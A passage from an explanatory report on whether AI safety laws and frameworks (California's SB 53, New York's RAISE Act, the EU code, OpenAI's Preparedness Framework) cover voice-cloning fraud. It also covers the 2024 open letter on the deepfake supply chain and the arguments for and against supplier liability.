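| EU code for general-purpose models, safety chapter | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | None | Manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers |
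| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's own models | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |

A model's size is usually measured by the number of calculations used to train it, which is roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learned from. The larger VibeVoice uses Qwen2.5, a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. Training it took about 8 × 10²³ calculations, less than a hundredth of California's threshold and about a twelfth of the EU's. Training the speech parts adds to this, but probably not nearly enough to reach either threshold.

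SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, not to remove voice cloning. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model committing what would be "theft by false pretense" if a human did it, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident causes more than $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A fraudster who types the script or speaks through the software is directing the model, so that fraud would not qualify. An automated caller might meet the oversight condition, but all the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 came to $893 million, less than the damage required from a single incident.

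New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a definition of critical harm that also started at $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. Neither version would have covered the theft from Arup, which was about a fortieth of that amount.

The EU code is voluntary and has no financial minimum. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last concerns attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A broad reading could cover a mass campaign of fake celebrity advertisements, but hardly a scam call to one person. Signatories must also consider other risks to society as a whole, and could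 choose to include large-scale fraud among them.

OpenAI's own framework became even less relevant to fraud in April 2025, when a new version stopped tracking persuasion, one of four dangerous abilities tracked in the first version from December 2023. The new version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. The change made little practical difference to voice cloning, which the company had already restricted by other means, but it means a better voice clone would not trigger the framework's strictest safeguards.

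Fraud could reasonably be left out of these rules, which exist for harms that society might not recover from. Thousands of separate thefts are a problem for consumer protection law, banks and the police, and adding every crime that AI can assist would make the rules harder to enforce. But consumer protection law has not filled the gap, at least in the United States, where the FTC abandoned its supplier clause.

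### The 2024 letter on the deepfake supply chain

In February 2024 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised an open letter, "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain", to ask governments to regulate the ability itself. Claims Journal (2024) reported more than 400 signatories on the first day, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, two former presidents of Estonia and researchers at Google DeepMind. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) reported more than 850 by 23 February.

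The letter called on governments to fully criminalise deepfake child pornography, punish anyone who knowingly creates or spreads harmful deepfakes, and require developers and distributors to prevent their products from making them. Suppliers would also be liable if their safeguards were too easy to get around. This liability would have been a heavy burden for suppliers of open-weight models, because users can often remove a safeguard by editing the code.

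*Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain*, by ControlAI, a campaign group with the same aim, argued that it would be easier to regulate the few companies that supply the underlying systems than millions of users. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) proposed holding developers, model providers and companies that rent out computing power accountable, as well as the people who make deepfakes. It compared this with the law on malware and child sexual abuse material, but the comparison is weak for voice cloning, which has many honest uses.

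The claim about a small number of suppliers is also less accurate now. Müller and Choong's game alone included speech from 138 systems, many of them open. A rule of this kind might have slowed the spread of good cloning models if several governments had adopted it in early 2024. It would achieve less now, because fraudsters could keep using the models already in circulation.

Opponents of such limits point to the people who would lose a useful tool. OpenAI's early partners used Voice Engine to translate videos in the speaker's own voice and to give distinctive voices to people who cannot speak. Doctors at a hospital group in Rhode Island restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had made for a school project. Researchers also need voice clones. Tang and Groh could not have run their tests without them, and companies train detectors on synthetic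 speech.

Most of these uses are compatible with a duty to check for consent, since the speaker wants the clone. The young patient's case is harder, because someone who has lost fluent speech may be unable to read out a consent sentence. OpenAI currently requires a new recording that matches the sample, which might exclude her. A law would need an exception for such patients, perhaps allowing a doctor or relative to confirm consent, and fraudsters would try to abuse the exception.

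Opponents also argue that criminals would keep using existing models. This is largely right about today's models, which already fool many listeners. The argument was less convincing in early 2024, because listeners still recognise older systems more easily than newer ones, so a fraudster limited to old software would have been at some disadvantage. It also applies less to abilities that are still improving, such as convincing emotion and live conversation.

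Legislators have since acted mainly on the letter's first two demands, through the TAKE IT DOWN Act and state laws such as New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's. The closest they have come to meeting the third is the EU's ban on systems that produce intimate deepfakes and India's rules on deceptive impersonation. But no US federal law or EU rule requires developers of general speech models to prevent their use for fraud, so the opponents have mostly got what they wanted on that point.
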